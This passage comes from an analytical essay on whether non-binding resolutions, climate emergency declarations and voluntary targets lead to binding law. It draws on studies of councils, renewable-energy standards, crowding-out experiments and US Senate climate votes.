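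Goodhind's count of early day motions and Defty's count of opposition-day motions show how many motions MPs at Westminster tabled, signed or passed. To calculate a success rate from either count, a researcher would have to trace each motion to any law that followed. "Sense of" resolutions in the US Congress would need the same tracing, which would be harder because no institution has to reply to them. The researcher would have to search later bills for the same subject and decide case by case what counted as a match.

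The European Parliament's rate of about a third is therefore a poor guide to other legislatures. It could overstate their rates, because most resolutions elsewhere do not go to an institution that must respond and can draft the law. It could also understate them, because members of most other legislatures can introduce a bill themselves, whereas members of the European Parliament must first persuade the Commission.

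### What a success rate leaves out

Even a perfect count would not show how many laws exist because Parliament asked for them. Suppose the Commission had already planned to act on 12 of the 18 requests it had received by June 2022, and eventually acted on 17. The success rate would be 94%, but the requests would have added only about 28 percentage points, because the Commission would have acted on 67% anyway.

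This worry is realistic because Parliament and the Commission talk before Parliament votes. Šefčovič told Parliament in 2022 that they had improved their "upstream exchange of information". Such contact may help Parliament persuade the Commission early. It may also let members learn what the Commission is already preparing and then request it. Both would raise the success rate, but only the first would give Parliament more influence over the law.

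The rate can also understate Parliament's influence. Parliament has to approve most EU legislation and can amend it, so members who fail to get a separate proposal may write the same rule into another bill. Anyone who counted only the Commission's response to the original request would record a failure, and would also miss national laws that copy a European draft.

Ridley reports that Maurer and Wolf suggest a "legislative footprint", in which the Commission would acknowledge Parliament's contribution to each of its proposals. This would provide better evidence because researchers could compare the credited passages with Parliament's original draft and with the Commission's earlier plans. They would need the earlier plans because the Commission could easily credit Parliament for an idea it already had.

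## Comparing places that made a declaration with places that did not

Comparing places that made a declaration with places that did not gives some idea of what would have happened without one, which a success rate cannot show. The largest sample comes from local *climate emergency declarations*. These are usually non-binding council resolutions, often with a target date for net zero, when greenhouse gas removals balance any remaining emissions. Darebin, in Victoria, Australia, made the first in December 2016. By November 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions in 40 countries had made one, according to ICLEI Oceania's *Cities of Darebin and Yarra lead the way* (2024).

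### What councils did after declaring

Most councils that declare an emergency go on to write a plan. Aidt's *Beyond the words* summarises a 2025 study of Victoria, where 39 of the 79 councils had declared by the end of 2022 and 34 of those 39 then produced a dedicated climate plan. The researchers checked 38 plans for five elements of what they call transformative action: cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, collaboration, biodiversity, the knowledge and aspirations of First Peoples, and justice. Thirty plans covered all five, but a single mention counted as coverage, and most plans concentrated on emissions and adaptation.

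The researchers followed only councils that had made a declaration, so there is no rate for the other 40 to compare with the 34 out of 39. They also stress the role of regional climate alliances, to which 38 of the 39 belonged. Membership would help explain the declarations only if it was much rarer among the other 40.

British councils were slower to produce plans. Howarth, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Local Climate Action in the UK*, counted 319 local authorities, about three in four, that made a declaration between November 2018 and December 2020. Only 62% of them had produced a new or updated plan by the end of 2020. The pandemic had taken up much of their staff time and money, which probably delayed some of the others.

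Gudde, Oakes and colleagues (2021), in *The role of UK local government in delivering on net zero*, read the official records of 308 local authorities that had made declarations. They found wide variation and ambiguity in what the authorities had committed to, how they would deliver it and how they would pay for it. When they looked again later, nearly all the authorities wanted to act, but planning was "very much work in progress". They concluded that councils would keep choosing their own routes and deadlines unless they had a legal net-zero duty and the money to carry it out. England's councils still had no such duty in 2025.

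British councils had made similar pledges before. From 2000, council leaders could sign the Nottingham Declaration, which committed them to a climate plan within two years. About half of authorities had signed by the late 2000s, according to *Party politics and the effectiveness of local climate change policy frameworks* (2023). According to Howarth, Barry and colleagues, central government then required councils to report on their emissions, but dropped the requirement in 2011 after only a few years. Councils kept making voluntary pledges.

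A plan binds nobody outside the council, but councils have some power to regulate. Climate Emergency UK's *The Local Climate Report* (2025), based on the campaign group's scoring of every UK council, found that only 18% of planning authorities had set net-zero standards for new homes. It also found that 37% of councils enforced the minimum energy-efficiency standards for rented homes, while 96% offered funding for home improvements. Councils were evidently much more willing to subsidise homeowners than to impose duties on builders and landlords. The average council scored 38%, and the group called the action since the declarations "tepid". The Independent's *Councils ‘underperforming’ on climate change action, say campaigners* reported that Tamworth, which made its declaration in November 2019, came last in the 2023 round with 8%.

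Climate Emergency UK wants a statutory duty for all councils. In *Climate Leadership and Governance Make UK Council Climate Action Easier* (2024), it points out that 49 of the 52 councils scoring 20% or less were in England and Northern Ireland, where councils had no such duty. But those two nations have 354 of the UK's 408 councils (87%) by Gudde and colleagues' count, so we would expect about 45 of the 52 to be there even if the duty made no difference. The campaigner quoted in The Independent also credits the higher Scottish and Welsh scores to "greater support, funding and power", which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the duty.

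### Why councils declared

For *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners about declarations by London's boroughs. They identified four routes to a declaration: actively from above, passively from above, actively from below and passively from across. The labels seem to refer to pressure from higher levels of government, from residents and from other boroughs. If a borough declared because its neighbours had, its declaration is weak evidence of its own commitment.

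The interviewees thought the declarations had three overlapping purposes: to state an intention, to make a political gesture and to stimulate local action. Making a gesture fits Mayhew's idea of position-taking, and stimulating action fits the stepping-stone effect, but the same declaration can do both. The researchers add that councils can treat a declaration as climate action in itself. This could start a substitution effect, although interviews cannot show whether any borough did less afterwards.

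The timing suggests that the declarations and the councils' climate plans had common causes. Most of the early British declarations came between December 2018 and October 2019, according to IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action*. A UN scientific panel had just reported on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, schoolchildren were on strike over the climate, and the protest group Extinction Rebellion was demanding that governments declare an emergency. These events could have led councils to write climate plans even without the declarations.

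Local politics may also explain both the declarations and the stronger policies. *Party politics and the effectiveness of local climate change policy frameworks* reports that English councils with Green councillors had stronger climate policies, though it found no such link for councils with Greens in the governing coalition. Green councillors who campaigned for a strong plan would presumably have voted for a declaration too.

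### Selection

*Selection* is a problem for any comparison in which places choose whether to declare. Those that do may already differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome:

observed gap = effect of declaring + gap that would have existed anyway

Figures in *Where Ambition Leads To More Action*, by the environmental charity Carbon Copy, show how large the second term can be. UK areas with a 2030 net-zero target cut emissions per person by 9.3% between 2017 and 2019, compared with 5.9% in areas with a 2050 target. Among areas with a 2050 target, those with a climate plan cut emissions by 6.5% and those without one by 4.6%. These differences alone do not show that the targets or plans caused the larger cuts.

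But most of these councils declared near the end of the period or after it. A council that declared in June 2019 had six months to influence the figures, probably before it had written a plan. Councils' own operations also generally produce less than 5% of the emissions in their areas, according to an analysis of 114 authorities from the University of Exeter. To cut an area's emissions by an extra 3.4% through its own operations alone, a council responsible for 5% of them would have to eliminate about two-thirds of its own emissions:

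3.4 / 5 = 0.68

Even a council responsible for 10% would have to eliminate a third. Very few could have done that in six months, so something other than the declarations must have caused nearly all of the gap. Perhaps greener residents were already driving less, or councils found it easier to promise rapid cuts where emissions were already falling quickly. Carbon Copy's co-founder, Ric Casale, acknowledged that the figures could not prove cause and effect.

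The gap is still useful as a baseline. If a later study found that areas with a 2030 target kept cutting emissions 3.4 percentage points faster every two years, that would only show that an earlier trend had continued.

### Studies with a comparison group

About half the councils in Victoria declared a climate emergency, which makes the state a good place for a comparison. In *Computational Analysis of Climate Policy*, Hicks (2025) built a tool around the language model GPT-4 to assess councils' climate policies, and checked its answers with policymakers from 11 councils. Councils that had declared were more likely to have a recent policy specifically about climate, and their policies focused more on urgency, setting priorities and social justice. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025), which applies the same tool to more than 90 documents,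 concludes that declaring influences policy and "goes beyond symbolic politics".

That conclusion goes too far. A council that has just declared an emergency will naturally write about urgency in its next plan, so the tool may partly be detecting the declaration. Newer documents may also sound more urgent because concern about the climate had grown by the time councils wrote them. A fairer test would compare documents of the same age and check whether the declaring councils' policies were already stronger before they declared.

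A *difference-in-differences* study deals with part of this problem by comparing changes rather than levels:

estimated effect = (change in places that declared) − (change in places that did not)

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having richer residents. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the declarations. Carbon Copy's figures suggest this was not true of British emissions, so a simple before-and-after comparison there would make the existing trend look like an effect.

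Maennig and Rohde (2025), in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, applied the method to German districts from 2015 to 2023 and found no significant difference in electric-car registrations between districts that declared and those that did not. This counts against the idea that residents treat a declaration as evidence and change what they buy. It is weaker evidence about government, since a council could hire climate staff and tighten its building rules without affecting car sales. The result also does not rule out a small effect.

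There is better evidence that practical preparation has an effect. *Do municipal efforts 'move the needle' in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* uses difference-in-differences to study US cities that built capacity by employing dedicated sustainability staff or completing a community-wide emissions inventory. Cities that completed an inventory significantly reduced emissions from homes between 2010 and 2015. However, the researchers had emissions data for only two years, so they could not check whether emissions in those cities were already following a different trend before 2010.

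Unlike an emissions inventory, a declaration may require no work and may not show officials where emissions come from. Millard-Ball (2012) suggests that climate plans, like inventories, could give officials useful information, in this case the cost of local measures, and could also make it harder for politicians to back out of specific commitments. But Millard-Ball points out that cities can get green buildings and cycle lanes through the market or ordinary policymaking, with or without a plan.

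*Crisis as catalyst?* argues for studying the diffuse effects of declarations on institutions instead of measuring linear policy progress. This is reasonable, since a declaration might change how departments work together long before emissions fall. But if institutions do change, some of that should eventually show up in job descriptions, budgets or planning decisions, which researchers could also compare across councils.

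### What happened when councils withdrew declarations

If a declaration supports a council's climate programme, withdrawing the declaration should weaken the programme. *UK*, a survey of reversals by the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration, lists several councils that have withdrawn theirs. Port Macquarie-Hastings in New South Wales declared in March 2021 and revoked the declaration by 7 votes to 2 in February 2022, after local elections. It kept its climate policy and removed only the word "emergency" from it, so there, at least, the policy did not depend on the declaration.

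Mornington Peninsula in Victoria went further. Its councillors unanimously declared a climate emergency in 2019, and the council then spent about A$11.7 million over three years on climate programmes, including wages. In April 2025, councillors voted 6 to 5 to scrap the declaration and the climate emergency plan. The spending shows that funding and staff can follow a declaration, though the council might have spent the money anyway. Because councillors scrapped the declaration and the plan together, any later fall in climate spending could be due to the loss of either, or to the change in opinion that led to the vote.

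In England, Reform UK won control of Durham and Kent councils in May 2025, and both rescinded their declarations within months. Durham's new leaders declared a "social care emergency" instead. Campaigners could still quote the old declaration, but most of the councillors now in charge had not voted for it.

### Voluntary and mandatory renewable-energy targets

US states offer a more direct test of whether soft commitments become law. Many have a *renewable portfolio standard*, which legally requires electricity suppliers to get a set share of their sales from renewable sources, as Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *State Renewable Portfolio Standards* explains. Others have set similar targets that are only voluntary. Some of these states later made their targets binding:

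| State | Voluntary target | Binding standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2001 | 2007 |
| Michigan | By 2007, not statewide | 2008 |
| Missouri | By 2007, not statewide | 2008 |
| Vermont | By 2007 | 2015 |
| Virginia | By 2007 | 2020 |
| North Dakota | By 2007 | None |
| South Dakota and Utah | By 2009 | None |
| Indiana | 2011 | None |
| Kansas | From 2015 | Until 2015 |

The share of states that moved from voluntary renewable energy standards to binding ones depends heavily on the starting date. The federal map *Renewable Portfolio Standards and State Mandates by State, 2007* names six states with voluntary standards, and five of them (83%) later adopted binding ones. Global Energy Monitor's *Renewable portfolio standard* includes a May 2009 list of five states with non-binding goals, and only Vermont and Virginia (40%) later made theirs binding. By 2009, the states most willing to regulate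 had already left the voluntary group.

Even the 83% figure is uncertain. The Institute for Energy Research dates Illinois's binding standard to 2007, so the map, which used data from January 2008, may already have been out of date. Officials could also disagree about what counted as binding. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Most states have Renewable Portfolio Standards* (2012) lists West Virginia among the states with a standard but notes that another organisation classed its target as a goal.

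States did not generally need a voluntary stage before adopting a mandate. At the end of 2003, 13 of the 17 state renewable energy programmes were already mandatory, according to the federal survey *State Renewable Energy Requirements and Goals*. By 2021, 30 states plus Washington, D.C. had binding standards and seven had voluntary targets, according to MultiState.

The states that did switch to binding standards also had other reasons to do so. In 2007, when Illinois adopted its standard, four states adopted new binding standards and eleven revised existing ones, mostly to strengthen them. Illinois might have adopted one regardless of what it did in 2001. Virginia left its target voluntary for more than a decade and made it binding in April 2020, a few months after Democrats won control of the legislature. The earlier target may have made drafting easier, but the change in party control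 is a more convincing explanation for the timing.

Some voluntary targets were modest. Indiana's, set in 2011, called for 10% clean energy by 2025 and allowed utilities to meet 30% of that with sources including "clean coal" and nuclear power. Legislators can pass a target like this without votes from anyone who would support a mandate. A mandate can also be turned into a voluntary goal. Kansas still had a mandate in 2013, when its officials took part in the survey for Clean Energy States Alliance's *The State of State Renewable Portfolio Standards* (2013), but its legislature made the standard voluntary in 2015.

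Supporters of mandates say voluntary targets achieve less. Before Virginia switched to a mandate, J.R. Tolbert of the industry group AEE told Utility Dive that the state lagged far behind Maryland and North Carolina, which had mandates and comparable resources. This comparison at least uses neighbouring states, but it has the same selection problem as Carbon Copy's figures, because states that want renewable power are more likely both to require it and to build it. A stronger study would follow each state's renewable generation for years before and after it switched. It would include Kansas, where growth should have slowed visibly after the mandate ended if the mandate had mattered.

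### Close votes and spillovers

Close votes could provide a better comparison than any of these. A council that passes a declaration by one vote probably resembles one that rejects it by one vote, since a single absence could have changed either result. If the two kinds of council later differed in staffing or regulation, the declaration would be a plausible cause. But enough close votes would be hard to find. Mornington Peninsula withdrew its declaration by one vote but had adopted it unanimously, and researchers would have to search council minutes for motions that failed.

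Even this method would miss effects that spread beyond the council that declared. If boroughs copy their neighbours, a declaration in one can change policy in another that never declares, which would narrow the gap between them and make the declaration look less effective. If hundreds of local declarations helped persuade a national parliament to pass a climate law, that law would apply to every council, so a comparison between councils would not show its effect. The councils that have not declared are also becoming fewer and less typical. Climate Emergency Declaration estimates that 96% of the UK's population now lives in an area where a council has declared.

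## Experiments on whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones

Experiments avoid the selection problem that arises when councils choose whether to declare a climate emergency. If researchers tell a random half of participants about a weak measure and then ask everyone about a strong one, the information probably explains any sizeable difference between the halves. However, the experiments mostly record what people say in surveys, and their weak measures are mainly company programmes, nudges and household habits rather than resolutions.

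Several of them report results as *Cohen's d*, which compares the gap between two groups with how widely individual answers vary:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.30, a random person from the more supportive group will be more supportive than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. That figure would be about 53% if d were 0.12, and 50% if there were no difference.

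### Evidence of crowding out

*Crowding out* happens when a weak measure reduces support for a strong one, which is the substitution effect at the level of individual opinion. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested for it by studying how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

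The result for activists is the most surprising, because the researchers reached them through Audubon, a bird conservation group, and Edelman expected organised, informed people like these to hold out for tangible results. But a programme that a whole industry joins may reduce pollution, and if it does, wanting less regulation is a reasonable response. A resolution doesn't reduce pollution, so the programme is more like working rules such as the 1970s guidelines for recombinant-DNA research, which were in force while Congress debated bills that it never passed.

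Six experiments published in 2019 examined crowding out. The weak measure was a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose otherwise. Electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The last three mainly compared people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first.

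| Experiment and participants | Chose the tax when it came alone or first | Chose the tax when the nudge was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (201 people) | 70% | 55% |
| 2 (800 people), standard description | 72% | 63% |
| 2, description stressing the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| 3 (802 people), green-energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| 3, retirement-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 4 (1,208 people, half of them asked about climate) | 61% | 43% |
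| 5 (641 alumni of a public policy school) | 76% | 59% |
| 6 (757 people across four groups) | 70% | 60% |

Participants could choose both the tax and the nudge, but many chose only the nudge. The differences in support for the tax in the second and sixth experiments could be due to chance, but the researchers estimated an effect size of d = 0.30 across all the climate experiments. The retirement nudge did not change support for the tax, so the effect was not simply a reluctance to adopt two policies at once. More than half of the alumni had worked in roles that involved public policy, and the effect also appeared when the researchers analysed this group separately.

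In the sixth experiment, the researchers also found two ways to remove the effect. When participants learned that the nudge would do little about total emissions, 72% chose the tax. When they learned instead that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts to other taxes, 73% did. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout. The researchers concluded that the nudge had given people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. If resolutions work the same way, telling people that a resolution has no legal force should prevent most of the harm, though sponsors who want credit for acting have little reason to do so.

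Household habits can have a similar effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a campaign in Japan encouraged people to save electricity. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* reports that the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people there about four years later. Half of them checked off the energy-saving actions they had taken during the campaign. The others either read about the campaign without a checklist or were told nothing about it. Those who completed the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax. If that is a relative fall, support of 50% would drop to 43.5%.

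Werfel's follow-up surveys give some idea of why. A checklist with only one very easy action made no significant difference, which fits Werfel's explanation that people became less supportive when they felt they had done enough. But Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that people were 15% less likely to support the tax if they ticked a box stating that recycling was important. This is the closest to a symbolic acknowledgment, because they only stated that something mattered. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison had included everyone who saw the box, even those who left it blank, since people who tick such a box may differ from the rest.

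A New Zealand experiment found crowding out without asking people about their own past behaviour. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that it involved 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some of them first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste, which reduced their support for climate policy but was less likely to reduce support for biodiversity policy. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) calls this a problem because national policy can often cut emissions more than households can.

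### Studies that found little or no crowding out

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, tested Werfel's checklist on Americans and found that it reduced support for a carbon tax only under narrow conditions. They analysed answers from 3,182 people in states served by one large electricity grid. One group ticked off the energy-saving things they did, a second did the same and then wrote about how these related to their values, and a third did neither. All three groups then read about a carbon tax of $50 a ton, described as a cost either to individuals or to industry.

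The checklist alone reduced support for the tax on individuals, with a d of 0.16. People who completed it were more likely to say the tax was unfair because they already did a lot, and this feeling statistically accounted for their lower support. Support did not drop significantly if they had also written about their values, or if industry would pay the tax. Without any checklist, describing the tax as a cost to industry raised support by a d of 0.98, about six times the size of the checklist's effect.

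The second study, with 1,599 people, used only the tax on individuals, and this time the checklist had no significant effect. Pooling the two studies gave a d of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), so the effect is probably real but small. Sparkman and colleagues had also changed the writing task to ask about identity, society and non-financial reasons for saving energy, and this version increased support (d = 0.17). About 57% of the people who did this task supported the tax, compared with 50% of those who had no task and 45% of those who only completed the checklist.

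Other American experiments also found little harm. In *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, Lacasse (2017) asked a randomly chosen group from 125 participants to adopt a new green habit for three weeks, and compared them with the rest. Those who adopted one became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but the habit had little direct effect on their support for policies to cut emissions. The study was small, but its participants changed their behaviour, whereas most of these experiments only asked people to remember or imagine something.

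Feeling that one has done enough may not be sufficient to cause crowding out. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?* summarises three US surveys from 2021 and 2022, two of them with more than 2,400 people. Reminders of past green behaviour strengthened people's belief that they had already done enough, but did not make them less willing to act collectively. The reminders also increased support for a carbon tax paid by companies, but did not change support for one paid by individuals. Raimi (2022) reviews this kind of research and concludes that crowding out is often small and can be avoided.

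The size of the effect seems to depend on what people believe the weak measure achieves and who would pay for the strong one. An AI safety law would put its most visible costs on companies, so the complaint "I already do a lot" is less relevant. People might still think the companies already do a lot, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that this belief can also reduce support for regulation.

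### Official statements and perceived norms

An official statement could instead increase support by changing *perceived norms*, which are people's beliefs about what others think and do. Legislators might then see a law as less risky, and the public might be more willing to say they want one.

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck tested part of this idea using the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Before the ruling, they ran an experiment on how people would react to a favourable or unfavourable decision, according to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). One group read an invented expert opinion that a favourable ruling was very likely, and another read that it was very unlikely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports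 that people who expected a favourable ruling thought acceptance was more common and became more accepting themselves.

The real ruling had a narrower effect. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that in a separate group of 1,063 people surveyed five times, perceived public support rose after the ruling, but personal attitudes did not reliably change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, written by one of the researchers, describes a sharp rise among both liberals and conservatives. The ruling applied to the whole country, so there was no comparison group, and some of the rise may have come from seeing other people celebrate rather than from the Court's decision.

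An official decision can also shift perceived norms in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against prevailing public opinion. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* draws on 5,489 interviews with a panel surveyed before the draft ruling leaked, after the leak and after the final ruling, and on another 10,107 interviews from the same periods. Personal opinions did not directly change, but people's estimates of public support for abortion rose. If this applies to legislatures, a resolution that most people disagree with could lead its opponents to think more people agree with them.

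The effects of a binding ruling are poor evidence of the effects of a resolution. A ruling changes people's legal rights, so newspapers cover it for weeks, while most people never hear of a resolution. A ruling also settles the question for the time being, which a resolution does not. But elected legislators have more reason than judges to follow public opinion, so people who do hear of a resolution might treat it as better evidence of what others think. Tankard and Paluck's first experiment is closer to the case of a resolution, because no law had changed when participants answered. However, participants were responding to the prospect of a binding ruling, and the experiment did not measure whether they wanted further legislation.

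### Experiments on symbolic politics and AI

No published experiment seems to have measured people's support for a binding law after telling them about a legislature's non-binding resolution. Three lines of research come fairly close.

In a field experiment reported in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with US state legislators who wrote to some of their constituents about issues on which they disagreed. The letters had no legal force, but they significantly moved constituents' opinions towards the legislator's. Because the letters came from real politicians, the experiment is good evidence that official statements can persuade, but only when people read them.

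Symbolic policies can also make costly ones easier to accept. Researchers ran a survey experiment in France on whether people were more supportive of costly climate policies when these came with symbolic ones. Drawing on this and two further studies, they argued that symbolic policies help by sending messages about fairness, the behaviour of elites and the government's credibility. This is a stepping-stone effect, but the public saw both kinds of policy as one package, whereas a resolution usually comes years before any law, and often no law follows.

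*Worth a Try?* (2025) tested how Americans respond to legislators who sponsor bills with no chance of becoming law, and found that voters who share the legislator's party and position strongly reward the sponsor. This supports Mayhew's account of why legislators take positions. A substitution effect would also require voters to then stop asking for a law, which the study does not show.

No experiment appears to have used an AI company's pledge or a voluntary AI commitment as the weak measure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a *conjoint experiment* in seven countries, in which respondents compared hypothetical rules whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.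 The experiment shows which kind of rule people prefer, but not whether an existing company pledge would reduce their support for a law.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores how well 16 companies kept the commitments they made to the US government in 2023. Researchers could use those scores in an experiment, telling one group only that the companies had made the commitments and another how well they had kept them. This would be similar to the sixth nudge experiment, in which some participants were told that the nudge would do little.

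*The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, gives weak evidence that a moderate AI measure can reduce support for an extreme one. In the poll, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre that would operate under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. However, many people would reasonably see mandatory safeguards as solving the problem. Given a choice between voluntary and required review, voters chose required review by 65% to 22%.

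### From survey answers to votes in a legislature

Even a large change in survey answers may not change a legislator's vote. In the fourth nudge experiment, support for the tax fell from 61% to 43%, so a majority became a minority. The same 18-point fall from 85% would still leave a majority of 67%. Results like these matter most in a referendum, where voters decide the outcome. Sparkman and colleagues cite the carbon tax that failed in Washington state in 2018.

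Legislators often go against public opinion. *Incongruent Voting or Symbolic Representation?* (2021) finds that members of the US House vote against the majority opinion in their district on one in three high-profile votes. Legislators also know more about the measures than most survey respondents. In three other survey experiments, people who were given information that legislators readily have moved closer to how legislators in their preferred party vote. A legislator whose staff can explain that a resolution has no legal force should be harder to reassure than a member of the public, although the results for officials and policy-school alumni suggest that knowledge only partly prevents people from being reassured.

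There is some direct, non-experimental evidence about legislators. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* finds that members of Congress vote in very similar ways on measures with no hope of becoming law and on measures that could change policy. This counts against the idea that members use symbolic votes to support things they would otherwise oppose. It is less informative about resolutions that pass without a recorded vote, and members' existing views could explain both kinds of vote.

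Timing is another difficulty. Most participants judge the strong measure minutes after hearing about the weak one, while a legislature may take years to move from a resolution to a bill. The feeling that enough has been done could fade long before then, unless politicians or companies keep reminding people of the weak measure.

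## Case histories: national climate law

Legislatures have made declarations about climate change for nearly thirty years, and the records often show what ministers and drafters were already doing at the time. The first famous declaration in the United States opposed a binding treaty.

### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

On 25 July 1997, the US Senate adopted the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). Governments were due to meet in Kyoto a little over four months later to finish a climate treaty. The resolution, named after Democrat Robert Byrd and Republican Chuck Hagel, said the United States should not sign an agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries, or that would seriously harm the US economy.

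According to a speech in the Congressional Record, the Clinton administration's chief negotiator told senators that developing countries were very unlikely to be part of any treaty signed at Kyoto. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway in 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

Many of the sponsors meant the resolution as obstruction, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can always stop one. The All Our Yesterdays blog post *US says, in effect, "screw our promises, screw the planet"*, which is very hostile to the resolution, describes the vote as the culmination of a well-funded corporate campaign. If that is right, the campaign and the two-thirds rule could have kept the United States out of Kyoto without the resolution.

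The resolution did show the president how the Senate was likely to vote, although the 95–0 result overstated opposition to climate policy, since some senators who voted for it later supported mandatory limits. It also gave opponents a text to quote for years. In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, Lieberman argued that the resolution's words "or thereafter" covered those talks too. So existing opposition was the main cause, and the resolution probably added some obstruction.

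Byrd-Hagel was a more credible signal than most resolutions because the Senate could carry out its threat by doing nothing. A resolution that promises a law is harder to believe because legislators still have to write the law and find the votes to pass it.

### The Senate's statements of 2005 and 2015

In June 2005 the Senate rejected, by 60 votes to 38, an amendment from John McCain and Joseph Lieberman to create a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade emission permits. On its next roll call, it voted 53–44 against killing a two-page statement by Jeff Bingaman, which it then adopted by voice vote. The statement said that Congress should enact "mandatory, market-based limits and incentives" to slow, stop and reverse the growth of emissions.

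At least 15 of the senators who voted to keep the statement had not voted for the binding amendment. James Inhofe, who opposed both, complained that a sense of the Senate "doesn't do anything except offer cover" (AIP, *Shift in Senate Thinking on Climate Change*, 2005). That may be unfair to some of the 15, who could have sincerely wanted mandatory limits but disliked McCain and Lieberman's version. Bingaman had been working on a different plan, but Pete Domenici, the Republican who chaired the energy committee, thought it too complex to add to the energy bill in time.

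The statement had also become weaker overnight. A draft published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2005), time-stamped the evening before the vote, contained a request that Congress act before the end of that year's session. The adopted text had no deadline, and its drafters had added the words "and incentives". Domenici co-sponsored it but still argued that voluntary cuts were the best approach. He pointed out on the floor that it "does not even say when" Congress should act. The drafters may have dropped the deadline to win Domenici's support, much as supporters of the right to disconnect weakened their own request to get a majority.

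The environmental group NRDC called the vote a "monumental sea change" in *Senate Says* (2005). The energy act the president signed that August promoted cleaner technology but set no limits on emissions. Bingaman and the Republican Arlen Specter introduced a cap-and-trade bill in 2007. In 2008, supporters of another bill got 48 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

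Legislators worked harder on the subject after the statement than before it, which counts against a substitution effect. But the statement did not lead to a cap-and-trade law either, because none passed. Even the later bills continued earlier efforts, since the Senate had already voted on a McCain-Lieberman proposal in 2003. The statement probably made little difference. It recorded majority support for a principle, but opponents in the Senate could make most bills need 60 votes.

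Binding federal limits came instead from the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 1999 campaigners petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use the act to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the act covered these gases, and the EPA formally found in 2009 that they endangered the public. Limits for new cars followed in 2010. This process began six years before Bingaman's statement and did not depend on it.

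In January 2015 the US Senate voted 98–1 that climate change "is real and not a hoax". Senator James Inhofe, who had written a book calling global warming a hoax, voted yes and said that the climate had always changed. On the same day, senators voted on whether human activity contributes "significantly" to climate change, but that amendment got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Both votes took place during debate on a bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Both chambers later passed the bill, and President Obama vetoed it.

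Ten months later, the Senate voted 52–46 to overturn the EPA's new limits on power plant emissions, and Obama vetoed that measure too. The 98–1 vote was therefore almost no indication of how senators would vote on regulation. Nearly every opponent of regulation could vote for the text because it did not state the cause of the warming or require anyone to act on it.

### The Green New Deal and the Inflation Reduction Act

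The Green New Deal resolution, introduced in February 2019 by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the House and Ed Markey in the Senate, was much more specific. It proposed a ten-year programme of public investment to reach net-zero emissions and create jobs. Neither chamber adopted it. In March the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, forced a procedural vote to embarrass its supporters. The motion failed 0–57, with 43 members of the Democratic caucus voting "present".

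In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act by votes of 51–50 in the Senate and 220–207 in the House. The act offered roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for things like wind farms and electric cars. Companies could ignore the credits without breaking the law, so most of the act was not binding regulation. The main exception was a charge on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities.

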